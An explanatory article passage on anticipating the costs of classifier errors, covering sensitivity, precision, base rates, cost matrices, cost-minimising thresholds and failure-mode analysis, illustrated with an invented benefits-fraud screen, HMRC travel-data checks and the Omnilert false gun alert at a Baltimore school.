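# Anticipating the costs of AI errors: misclassification costs, decision thresholds and human review of uncertain cases

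## How a score becomes a decision, and the two ways it can be wrong

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. Benefits agencies use classifiers to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, and hospitals use them to pick out scans that may show cancer. Banks and online platforms use them to screen payments and posts. Every classifier gets some cases wrong, and some mistakes do more harm than others. An agency loses money when it pays a fraudulent claim, but an honest claimant whose payment is stopped may miss the rent. Anticipating the costs of AI errors means working out, before a system goes into use, what mistakes it will make, how much harm each kind does, and which cases a person should review.

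### From score to action

Most classifiers reach a decision in two stages, as Ferrer (2022) explains in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. The system first gives each case a score, which is ideally the probability that the case is positive. A positive case is one of the kind the system is meant to find, such as a fraud, a cancer or a banned post. A separate step then turns the score into a decision, usually by comparing it with a threshold, the score at which the action taken on a case changes. If the threshold is 0.6, cases that score 0.5 and 0.7 are treated differently.

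A decision can be a choice between actions rather than a label. In Ferrer's medical example, the patient either has a brain tumour or does not, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or do more tests. The same score can also lead to different actions in different places. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a cancer centre, doctors can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Elsewhere, they can use it to decide whether to refer the patient to a cancer centre. The harm from a wrongly high score therefore depends on how doctors use it. It can lead to an unnecessarily extensive operation for one woman and an unnecessary referral for another.

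In a similar case in 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, used Home Office travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC matched records without calculating a score, but a match worked as a flag. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, covers 23,794 claims on which HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry. HMRC eventually confirmed 38% of them as ineligible. Another 59% turned out to be eligible or dropped out of the enquiry after a check of employment records, and the rest were still open in April 2026. When HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it improved the targeting and also changed what follows a match, giving claimants at least a month to send evidence before it suspends anything. An eligible parent who is matched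 by mistake now faces some paperwork at first, rather than a sudden loss of income.

### The two errors

Suppose a benefits agency screens 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The base rate is the share of all incoming cases that are truly positive, which here is 2%. That figure is plausible. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC estimates fraud and error at 2.0% of Child Benefit spending, though that is a share of money, not of claims.

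The agency's screen catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the valid ones. Every claim then falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Valid | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The 490 valid claims that the screen flags are false positives, or negative cases treated as positive. The 20 frauds that it clears are false negatives, or positive cases treated as negative. The other two cells hold the correct decisions, 180 true positives and 9,310 true negatives.

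Three percentages summarise the table, and it's easy to mix them up:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags: 180 out of 200, or 90%. Machine-learning papers often call it recall.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly negative cases that the system clears: 9,310 out of 9,800, or 95%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 180 out of 670, or about 27%.

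### Why only 27% of the flagged claims are fraudulent

Almost three in four of the claims a fraud screen flags can be valid, even though the screen correctly classifies 90% of frauds and 95% of valid claims.

The reason is that valid claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. The screen makes a mistake on only 5% of the valid claims, but 5% of 9,800 is 490, and that is far more than 90% of 200. In general,

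precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

For the agency this gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), which is the same 27%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 20% of the claims were fraudulent, the same screen would flag 1,800 frauds and 400 valid claims, and its precision would be 82%. If only 0.2% were fraudulent, it would flag 18 frauds and 499 valid claims, and its precision would be about 3%. An agency buying a screen therefore needs to know the base rate among its own claims, as well as the screen's sensitivity and specificity, to estimate how many of the flags will be right.

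The formula also implies that when positives are rare, a small gain in specificity raises precision more than a large gain in sensitivity does. If the agency's screen caught every fraud and still flagged 490 valid claims, precision would rise only to 29%. To get half its flags right while still catching 180 frauds, the screen would have to clear about 98.2% of valid claims instead of 95%.

Precision in real benefit checks varies a good deal. In HMRC's 2024 pilot of the travel-data scheme, 54% of the matches it investigated proved ineligible, compared with 38% in the 2025 rollout. Reviews of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, find problems less often. A research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21% of them identify a payment error, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

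These figures are less certain than the ones in the invented table, because an agency knows only what its own checks find. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so its count of ineligible claimants may include some who were eligible but never answered the letter. Partway through the rollout, it also began to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks it likely that this made eligibility easier to establish, so some of the drop from 54% to 38% may reflect that change rather than worse matching. The figures also don't measure sensitivity, because they cover only the claims that somebody examined and so omit the equivalents of the 20 missed frauds.

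### Moving the threshold

The agency can change its mix of errors by moving the threshold, without changing the classifier. If it lowers the threshold, it flags some claims that it used to clear. Each of these is either a fraud that it used to miss or a valid claim that it now flags by mistake. So false negatives fall or stay the same, while false positives rise or stay the same. Raising the threshold does the reverse.

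The agency has to trade one error against the other because the scores of fraudulent and valid claims overlap. Some honest claims look odd (an irregular income, two addresses in a year), and some frauds look ordinary. If every fraudulent claim scored higher than every valid one, the agency could put the threshold in the gap and avoid both errors. Reducing both at once takes a classifier that separates the two groups better, which usually means better data or a better model.

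The two ends of the scale are easy to work out. With the threshold above every score the agency pays every claim, and with the threshold at zero it flags every claim:

| Rule | Frauds missed | Valid claims flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Use the screen | 20 | 490 | 94.9% |
| Flag every claim | 0 | 9,800 | 2.0% |

Accuracy here is the share of all cases that the system gets right. If accuracy were all that mattered, the agency should drop the screen, because paying every claim is 98% accurate even though it catches no fraud. The screen scores lower because it makes 510 errors, compared with 200 from paying every claim, and accuracy counts all errors equally. The screen catches 180 frauds that would otherwise be missed, but it wrongly flags 490 claims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is, which accuracy doesn't measure.

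In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out that a judge who relied on the most accurate classifier for criminal sentencing would treat a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for evaluating classifiers at two of the conferences, ICML (a leading machine-learning conference) and FAccT (which is devoted to the fairness and accountability of such systems). The assumption that both errors are equally bad is hard to defend in medicine, where, according to Van Calster and colleagues, false negatives and false positives almost always have different consequences and false negatives are typically worse.

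The usual remedy is to measure expected cost: the average cost of a decision, with each outcome weighted by its probability. To calculate it the agency needs a cost matrix, a table giving the cost of each pairing of decision and truth. If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula is short:

expected cost = base rate × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a false negative + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false positive.

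For the screen, this comes to 0.002 times the cost of a missed fraud plus 0.049 times the cost of a wrongly flagged claim. For paying every claim, it comes to 0.02 times the cost of a missed fraud. The screen is therefore cheaper if a missed fraud costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a wrongly flagged claim (490 divided by 180). Below that ratio, paying every claim is cheaper. The best threshold also depends on these two costs, and estimating them is a separate task.

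When both errors cost the same, this calculation reduces to accuracy. Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that expected cost should replace most of the measures that machine-learning researchers use for decisions, and finds it surprising that they rarely use its general form. In a 2022 paper, she also suggests a simple check on any system, which is to divide its expected cost by that of the best rule that treats every case alike. A result above 1 means the organisation would be better off without the system, at least at its present threshold. The agency's screen gets 2.55 if both errors cost the same, and about 0.35 if a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a wrongly flagged claim.

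Estimating the costs of the two errors involves some guesswork, but so does choosing accuracy as the measure, because it assumes that the two costs are equal. For most benefits agencies and hospitals, that is probably one of the worse guesses they could make.

### Who acts on the score

The screen flags claims, but we have not yet specified who does what next. The *AI RMF 1.0*, a risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the main possibilities: an AI system can make decisions by itself, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. These would have quite different results for the invented agency.

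**The system decides alone.** Software stops payment on the 670 flagged claims and pays the other 9,330. No caseworker reads any of the claims, and the 490 people whose valid claims were flagged find out when the money does not arrive.

**The system decides some cases and refers the others to people.** The agency could, for instance, let the software pay the 9,330 cleared claims and send the 670 flagged ones to caseworkers. If the caseworkers made no mistakes, they would find 180 frauds and release 490 valid claims, but they would never see the 20 frauds among the cleared claims.

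**The system only advises.** Caseworkers see the scores but decide all 10,000 claims themselves. This takes by far the most staff time, but it gives them some chance of noticing the 20 missed frauds.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that a system may detect high uncertainty about a case and still continue unless its designers have built in a way to refer the case to a person. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of software that reviews welfare benefit documents, which should alert a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared.

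It can also be hard to tell which arrangement an agency has. Amsterdam's 2023 Smart Check pilot looks like advice. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, an algorithm labelled each welfare application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. As the department stresses, staff make every decision on the selected claims. But a claim the model does not select may get no review at all, in which case the system has in effect decided alone.

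It also matters whether staff check a match before or after payments stop. In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff looked for evidence of a job in the UK before anyone opened an enquiry, which removed 12% of the matches while the claimants' payments continued. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC was short of experienced staff and moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. It brought back a simplified version of the check that October, and by mid-November it had reinstated 5,327 payments as a result.

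## Listing the possible mistakes and putting a cost on each

The agency needs to list the possible mistakes and their consequences before it can put a cost on any of them. For example, it can't say what a wrongly flagged claim costs until it knows what happens to the claimant next.

Engineers have a standard way of drawing up such a list, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). It has a long history in high-risk projects, including the space shuttle and American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe it in seven steps:

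1. List everything the system has to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong (the failure modes).
3. Describe the effect of each failure, and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause, and rate how often it is likely to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that might reveal the failure, and rate the chance of detecting it.
6. Multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number".
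7. Decide what to do about each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

For an AI system that sorts cases, the natural place to start is with its outputs. The team takes each output in turn and asks how it could be wrong, what action would follow, who would be hurt and how badly, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether anyone would notice. If the invented agency let its software stop payment on flagged claims, part of its list might look like this:

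| Event | What could be wrong | What follows | Who is hurt, and can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags a claim | The claim is valid | Payment stops | The claimant. The agency can pay arrears later, but it can't reverse an eviction | The claimant, at once. The agency, if the claimant complains |
| Software clears a claim | The claim is fraudulent | Payment goes out | Taxpayers. The agency may recover some of the money | Probably nobody |
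| Software labels a claim as fraud | The claimant made an honest mistake | A fraud investigation | The claimant. Suspicion may outlast the correction | The claimant |
| Software scores an unusual claim | The model never learned from claims like it | Either payment or a stop, more or less arbitrarily | Claimants or taxpayers | Nobody, unless staff track how claims are changing |
| Software produces no score | A file failed to load | Payment waits | Everyone in the file. Late rent may bring charges | Claimants, then staff |
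| Caseworker withdraws a flag | The stop order stays in the payment system | Payment stays stopped | The claimant, for longer | The claimant. The caseworker thinks the matter is closed |

Severity and reversibility are worth assessing separately. A family can often recover from a payment that arrives two days late, but perhaps not from one that arrives two months late, so the harm from wrongly stopping a payment depends partly on how quickly someone notices. An agency that built its list of mistakes from its complaints file would leave out missed frauds, because nobody complains about them.

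The case for using FMEA on AI rests mostly on its record in other industries. Rismani and colleagues showed the method to 30 people at six companies who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and interviewed them about it. The interviewees liked its structure, but they doubted that they could think of every failure mode, and some pointed out that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people and the system interact. These were first impressions, as nobody in the study had used FMEA on a live system and measured whether it prevented harm. The interaction between people and an AI system mattered a good deal at a school near Baltimore three years later.

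### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police with their guns drawn handcuffed and searched a group of teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating crisps after football practice. Omnilert, a system that checks the school's camera footage for objects resembling guns, had flagged him.

People checked the flag twice. Omnilert's monitoring staff first reviewed the alert and forwarded it, as Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school district safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it in the second check, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

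The matter should have ended there, because under the district's protocol the district's safety department decides whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts only for awareness. But at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

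Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports the main findings. The notification had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone could miss the later text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. The district told investigators that it had trained its administrators in person, but it had no attendance logs to confirm this. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

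The principal's role is still disputed. Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The inspector general says the principal hadn't seen it. The district's position also changed. Its spokesperson initially said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer, The Banner reported that week. If the spokesperson could read the protocol that way, it probably wasn't clear to principals either.

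The first human check let a false positive through, and the second caught it within two minutes. The process failed after that, because the cancellation didn't reach someone who was still acting on the original alert. A standard FMEA could easily miss this, because it rates how likely people are to notice a mistake, and here three people noticed almost immediately. The team also needs to ask whether the person who notices a mistake can stop the actions it has triggered.

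Another method from safety engineering, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is better suited to this question. The team draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back, then looks for instructions that could be missing, wrong or late, such as a cancellation that doesn't reach the person about to call the police. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed thought STPA would take more training and coordination between teams than FMEA, and some wanted evidence that it worked before trying it. An agency without much time could do an FMEA and add a row for each handover between people.

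As with HMRC's travel matches, the cost of a false alarm at Kenwood depended on what people did with it. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review, because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome". That judgement about costs leads to a lot of false alarms. The inspector general found that monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required notifying the police. If the two figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required notifying the police. The students' complaint says that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but Matthews points out that this doesn't quite follow, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. A false alarm may well be worth it if it takes a trained reviewer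 a few seconds, but it is much harder to justify if it sends armed police to a group of teenagers.

### Errors that a two-by-two table leaves out

The same product has also been accused of the opposite mistake. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student, and Omnilert's system did not detect the gun. The company's chief executive said the weapon had not been visible to the cameras, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. If that is right, the software may have made no mistake on any image it received, but the school still had a gun that went undetected. A table of true and false positives counts only the cases that reach the classifier, so the list of possible mistakes should also include cases that don't.

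**Inputs unlike the training data.** A model learns from past cases, so its scores may be unreliable for new kinds of cases. Suppose a flood forces thousands of people to move. Many honest claimants will suddenly have two addresses in a year, which the agency's model has learned to treat as suspicious. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include this kind of change in an FMEA table for AI and list new users, new sensors and new policies among its causes. One way to detect it is to keep a set of cases with known answers and watch for errors on them. They suggest controls such as re-evaluating the system and routing cases more conservatively. For the agency, more conservative routing could mean sending claims from the flooded area to caseworkers.

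**Many cases wrong at once.** The agency's screen wrongly flags 5% of valid claims. If these errors were independent, each batch of 9,800 valid claims would contain about 490 of them, rarely more than 45 above or below that number. A different screen could have the same average error rate but make no false positives in 19 batches out of 20, then flag every valid claim in the twentieth because somebody changed a date format. In that batch, 9,800 people would lose their payments together, and the appeals office couldn't cope. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud through one automated system.

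Shared causes of error also weaken backup checks. If a model misses 10% of frauds, adding a second model that also misses 10% reduces the misses to 1% only if the two fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

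**Confusions among several classes.** Suppose the agency sorts claims into valid claims, honest mistakes and frauds. There are now six possible errors instead of two, and with five classes there would be 20 (in general, *k* classes give *k* × (*k* − 1)). They can differ a great deal. Treating an honest mistake as a valid claim loses some money, while treating it as fraud could lead to a prosecution. The agency can handle this by giving each pairing of action and true class its own cost, then working out

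expected cost of an action = the sum, over all classes, of (probability of the class × cost of the action if the case belongs to that class).

The system works out the expected cost of each action and takes the action with the lowest. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply a cost for every combination of action and true class, so it makes sense to merge any classes that lead to the same action and cause similar harm when misclassified.

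### The trouble with multiplying ratings

The list will soon be too long to treat every item equally, so FMEA ranks the items by a risk priority number, the product of severity and other ratings. The number doesn't mean much, because the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without measuring the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, as multiplying the ratings assumes.

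Suppose the agency's team gives a wrongful stop 9 for severity, 4 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of noticing, for a product of 72. It gives a missed fraud 3, 3 and 9, for a product of 81, so missed frauds go to the top of the list. The choice of 3 for the severity of a missed fraud was close to arbitrary. If the team had chosen 2, a wrongful stop would still be rated more severe, but the missed fraud's product would drop to 54 and wrongful stops would come first.

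Multiplying the ratings also means that a failure that kills someone but almost never happens (10 × 1) gets the same score as a trivial one that happens constantly (1 × 10), if they are equally hard to notice. The third scale has to run from easy to notice (1) to hard to notice (10). The summary by Rismani and colleagues reverses it, and a team that followed it literally would prioritize the failures it was most likely to catch anyway.

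In 2019 the American and German car industries dropped the risk priority number from their joint FMEA handbook and replaced it with a table that gives each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity. This avoids multiplying the ratings, but somebody still has to decide which priority each combination gets. Another alternative is fuzzy scoring, which lets a rating be partly "high" and partly "medium". *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists it as a way to make the ratings less subjective, and notes that its rules need tuning. Fuzzy scoring helps when experts disagree about a rating, but it doesn't by itself turn ratings that only give an order into measurements.

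It is best to estimate real quantities where the data allow it. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its expected severity. If severity is in dollars, or in days without income, the multiplication is valid because $2,000 is twice as much as $1,000. A classifier's designers are better placed than most engineers to make these estimates, since they can test the classifier on past cases to estimate how often each common error will occur. Ratings are still useful in a first pass through the list, to decide which failures need a proper estimate.

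Nobody can estimate the expected cost of some failures. An interviewee in the study by Rismani and colleagues complained of not knowing whether a harm was 10% or 90% likely. Averages can also mislead when most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which Pan and colleagues say is common for AI systems that act by themselves. For these failures, it may be better to rule out the action that could cause them than to put a cost on them. A school district could decide that no alert leads to a police call until its safety staff have confirmed it, whatever the expected costs are.

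### The cost matrix

For ordinary errors, the agency can now fill in its cost matrix. These are the prices it uses:

| | Claim is fraudulent | Claim is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Stop payment | $0 | $9,000 |
| Pay | $1,000 | $0 |

A wrongful stop (a false positive) costs $9,000, which covers lost income, borrowing at high interest, some chance of eviction, and the staff time spent on the appeal. A missed fraud (a false negative) costs the agency the $1,000 it pays out. The cost ratio, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative, is therefore 9.

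The zeros need some explanation, because correct decisions are rarely free. Petrides and Verbeke (2020), in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*, give the usual way of getting rid of these costs. For each true state of the case, you subtract the cost of the right decision from the cost of the wrong one:

- net cost of a false positive = cost of a false positive − cost of a true negative
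- net cost of a false negative = cost of a false negative − cost of a true positive.

Suppose a bank loses $500 when it misses a fraudulent payment and spends $20 on paperwork when it catches one. Missing the fraud leaves the bank $480 worse off than catching it, so $480 goes in the cost matrix. Subtracting the $20 doesn't change which decision is cheaper, because it reduces the cost of both options equally in any given case. It does change the total, so the bank would need to add back $20 for each fraudulent payment when it draws up a budget.

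#### When the cost depends on the case

In many applications the cost of an error varies from case to case. Petrides and Verbeke use the example of credit card fraud. If the bank accepts a fraudulent transaction, it loses the transaction amount. If it holds up a legitimate one for a security check, it pays the overhead of the check, such as contacting the cardholder, and that overhead can be the same whatever the transaction amount. If a check costs $5 and each purchase has a 2% chance of fraud, the check is worth making on a $4,000 purchase, where the expected loss is $80, but not on a $40 purchase, where the expected loss is 80 cents.

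The agency's $1,000 is also an average, and the agency could use the actual amount of each claim instead. About 27% of the claims it flags are fraudulent, so stopping a flagged claim costs $6,580 on average (about 73% of $9,000), and paying it costs on average about 27% of the claim's value. Stopping costs less only when the claim is worth more than about $24,500. This assumes that large flagged claims are no more likely to be fraudulent than small ones. It also assumes that losing a large payment hurts an honest claimant no more than losing a small one. That second assumption seems unlikely to hold, so the true cut-off is probably higher.

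#### When someone else pays

The bank's $5 figure for a security check covers only its own expense and leaves out the effect on a customer whose card doesn't work at the till. An agency makes the same omission on a larger scale when it prices its errors from its own accounts, which include money lost to fraud but not a claimant's missed rent payments.

This can reverse the decision. By the earlier calculation, stopping every flagged claim is better than paying every claim only if a missed fraud costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a wrongful stop. If a missed fraud costs $1,000, a wrongful stop would have to cost less than about $367. An agency that counted only its own costs, perhaps an hour or two of staff time to deal with the complaint, could easily arrive at a lower figure and conclude in good faith that it should stop payments automatically. At $9,000 per wrongful stop, the same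 policy would cost far more than paying every claim.

The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed raised this problem. They wanted the analysis to state who suffers each effect, and they asked for guidance on how far to protect their company's interests rather than those of users or society. FMEA doesn't settle that question. In Baltimore County, most of the harm from the false alarm fell on the students. Allen is in therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him, The Banner reported. The students are suing to shift some of the cost to the organisations that made the decisions. They want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

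### Asking people how bad each error is

A month of wrongly stopped benefits has no market price, so the agency has to ask people for their judgement. Asking them to compare errors is easier, and probably more useful, than asking "What does a false positive cost?" The agency can ask whether someone would rather it wrongly stopped one valid claim or paid one fraudulent one, then raise the number of fraudulent claims until the person finds it hard to choose. That number is their cost ratio. Someone who is indifferent between one wrongful stop and nine missed frauds has a ratio of 9, so if a missed fraud costs $1,000, a wrongful stop costs $9,000.

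The question should describe what actually happens, for example "a parent with a valid claim gets no money for four weeks", since people can't judge the harm of a "false positive" in the abstract. It's also sensible to ask the question in more than one way. A person who accepts nine missed frauds to avoid one wrongful stop should also accept 90 to avoid ten. If they don't, their answer is rough, and the agency should record a range.

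Who is asked may matter more than how the questions are worded. Several interviewees told Rismani and colleagues that their teams had blind spots, and that finding outsiders with the right experience and getting them up to speed was expensive. A benefits agency could convene a panel of caseworkers, fraud investigators, people who handle appeals, and claimants who have had payments stopped. Members can answer privately first, then see the spread of answers, discuss it and answer again. If investigators and claimants still disagree, averaging their answers would hide the panel's most useful finding. It would be better to use both figures in the analysis and see whether they lead to different decisions.

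The best-known government example is the work on parole and probation by Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Forecasting Murder within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* (2009), Berk, Sherman and colleagues used more than 60,000 cases from Philadelphia's probation and parole department to forecast who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of starting supervision. Berk thinks officials should set the relative costs of the two errors before anyone builds the model, because an algorithm treats them as equal by default. In Philadelphia, failing to identify a future killer counted as roughly ten times as bad as a false alarm. That is a cost ratio of 0.1, which, unlike the benefits agency's ratio, treats the missed case as the worse error.

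A ratio like that is easier to accept when a false alarm means closer supervision in the community. If a parole board used the same forecast to keep people in prison, each false alarm would take away someone's freedom, and the officials would need to decide again what ratio to accept.

Berk's models are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a different sample of past cases. When each sample includes more of the rare violent cases, the forest predicts violence more often. Berk adjusts the sampling until the forest makes about ten false positives for every false negative, the ratio the officials chose.

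This has the advantage that officials can see what they are getting, but a ratio of error counts isn't really a ratio of costs. The agency's screen makes 490 false positives and 20 false negatives, which is 24.5 to 1, and nobody there thinks that a missed fraud is 24.5 times as bad as a wrongful stop. The counts depend heavily on how rare frauds are and on how good the screen is. What the officials' answer should control is the trade at the margin, meaning how many extra false positives they would accept to avoid one more false negative. (Every threshold implies some such ratio, whether or not anyone chose it.)

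Another worry is that officials don't bear the two costs equally. If someone on probation commits a murder, the newspapers will report it and the department will have to explain itself. If the department supervises a hundred people more closely than it needed to, hardly anyone will find out. So the ratio officials give may reflect the blame they expect as well as the harm to the public. That is a good reason to publish the ratio and to ask people outside the department for theirs.

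### When the cost is uncertain

Even a careful panel will produce a range of cost estimates, and the agency doesn't always need to narrow it. It can work out the best decision at each end of the range and at points in between, and see whether the decision changes.

*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (Belani, 2009) assigns costs to the errors of a classifier that detects damaging edits by anonymous users. Belani thought that undoing a good edit (a false positive) was worse than missing a bad one (a false negative), but didn't know how much worse. He therefore fixed the cost of a false negative at 1 and varied the cost of a false positive from 1 to 50. For each value, he found the threshold that gave the lowest total cost on a set of past edits. The best threshold rose with the cost of a false positive. Above a cost of 30 it reached 1, which means that the model should never act. Someone who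 is sure that the right figure is above 30 therefore doesn't need to settle on an exact one and can leave the edits to human editors.

Belani also reports that the best threshold was 0.808 when a false positive cost 4 times as much as a false negative. Of the new edits tested at that threshold, 17.9% were vandalism that the classifier caught, 25.4% were vandalism that it missed, and 2.8% were good edits that it wrongly flagged. If a false negative costs 1, the average cost per edit is 0.37 (4 × 0.028 + 0.254), about 15% less than the 0.43 for doing nothing. The saving disappears at this threshold once a false positive costs more than about 6.4 times as much as a false negative (17.9 divided by 2.8), so a team that chose the threshold using a ratio of 4 when the true ratio was 10 would have done better not to use the classifier.

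These figures depend on the data. Belani counted an edit as vandalism if someone later restored the earlier version of the page, so the count will include some honest edits that other editors disliked. By this definition, 43% of the edits in the sample were vandalism, which is far above the 2% of the agency's claims that are fraudulent.

### The agency's bill without human review

With prices of $9,000 and $1,000, the agency can compare its two simplest policies for the 10,000 claims:

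| Policy | Missed frauds | Wrongful stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 200 × $1,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Stop every flagged claim automatically | 20 × $1,000 | 490 × $9,000 | $4,430,000 |

Stopping every flagged claim costs about 22 times as much as having no screen. The 490 valid claims account for $4.41 million, almost all of that cost.

The costs are uncertain, but a panel could disagree widely about them and still agree not to let the software stop payments by itself. If a wrongful stop cost only $3,000, automatic stopping would still cost $1.49 million. For the policy to break even, a wrongful stop would have to cost less than the $367 worked out earlier, or, if wrongful stops stayed at $9,000, the average missed fraud would have to cost more than $24,500.

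To decide whether the screen is worth having, the agency could compare it with paying every claim. The screen flags 180 of the 200 frauds, and stopping those without harming anyone else would save $180,000. That is the most the agency could gain from these flags, before the cost of checking them.

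## Setting the threshold that minimises expected cost

Stopping all 670 flagged claims costs the agency far too much, but some of those claims are much more likely to be fraudulent than others. The agency could stop only the claims with the highest scores and pay the rest. The two costs in its matrix determine how high a claim's score should be before the agency stops it.

### Deriving the threshold

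Suppose a claim has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the agency stops payment, there is a 1 − *p* chance that the claim is valid and the stop does $9,000 of harm. If it pays, there is a chance *p* that it loses $1,000. So

expected cost of stopping = (1 − *p*) × $9,000

expected cost of paying = *p* × $1,000.

For a claim scored 0.8, stopping it costs $1,800 on average and paying it costs $800, so the agency should pay, even though the claim is probably fraudulent. For a claim scored 0.95, stopping it costs $450 and paying it costs $950, so the agency should stop it. At 0.9, both options cost $900.

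The same steps work for any pair of costs. If C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, acting is at least as cheap as not acting when (1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN. Rearranging gives

act when *p* ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

For the agency, this is 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.9. Elkan (2001) gives the standard statement of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and stresses that the best action can suit the less likely class, as it does for the claim scored 0.8.

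The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If they do cost something, the agency can use the net costs from the previous section instead. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. With a cost ratio of *r*, the threshold is *r* ÷ (1 + *r*).

Many programs use a default threshold of 0.5. Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues (2021) explain in *To Do or Not to Do* that this threshold maximises the expected number of correct decisions. With it, the agency would stop a claim scored 0.6, at an expected cost of $3,600, even though paying the claim would have an expected cost of $600.

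The rule also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, which the next section examines, and that the agency can decide each claim separately. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows how a shortage can make separate decisions impossible. In its example, 100 of 1,000 people have COVID-19, and missing a case costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. One model flags 200 people, 80 of them infected, at a total cost of $500. But if the hospital has only 100 test kits and picks 100 of the 200 at random, the cost rises to $1,200. A model that flags fewer people, a larger share of whom are infected, costs $780, so the shortage changes which model is best.

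### What a threshold implies about costs

The formula also works backwards. A threshold *t* is the cheapest one only if the cost ratio is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), so anyone who chooses a threshold is acting as if that were the ratio:

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1/19 | A false negative is 19 times as bad |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | A false negative is 4 times as bad |
| 0.5 | 1 | Both errors are equally bad |
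| 0.9 | 9 | A false positive is 9 times as bad |
| 0.99 | 99 | A false positive is 99 times as bad |

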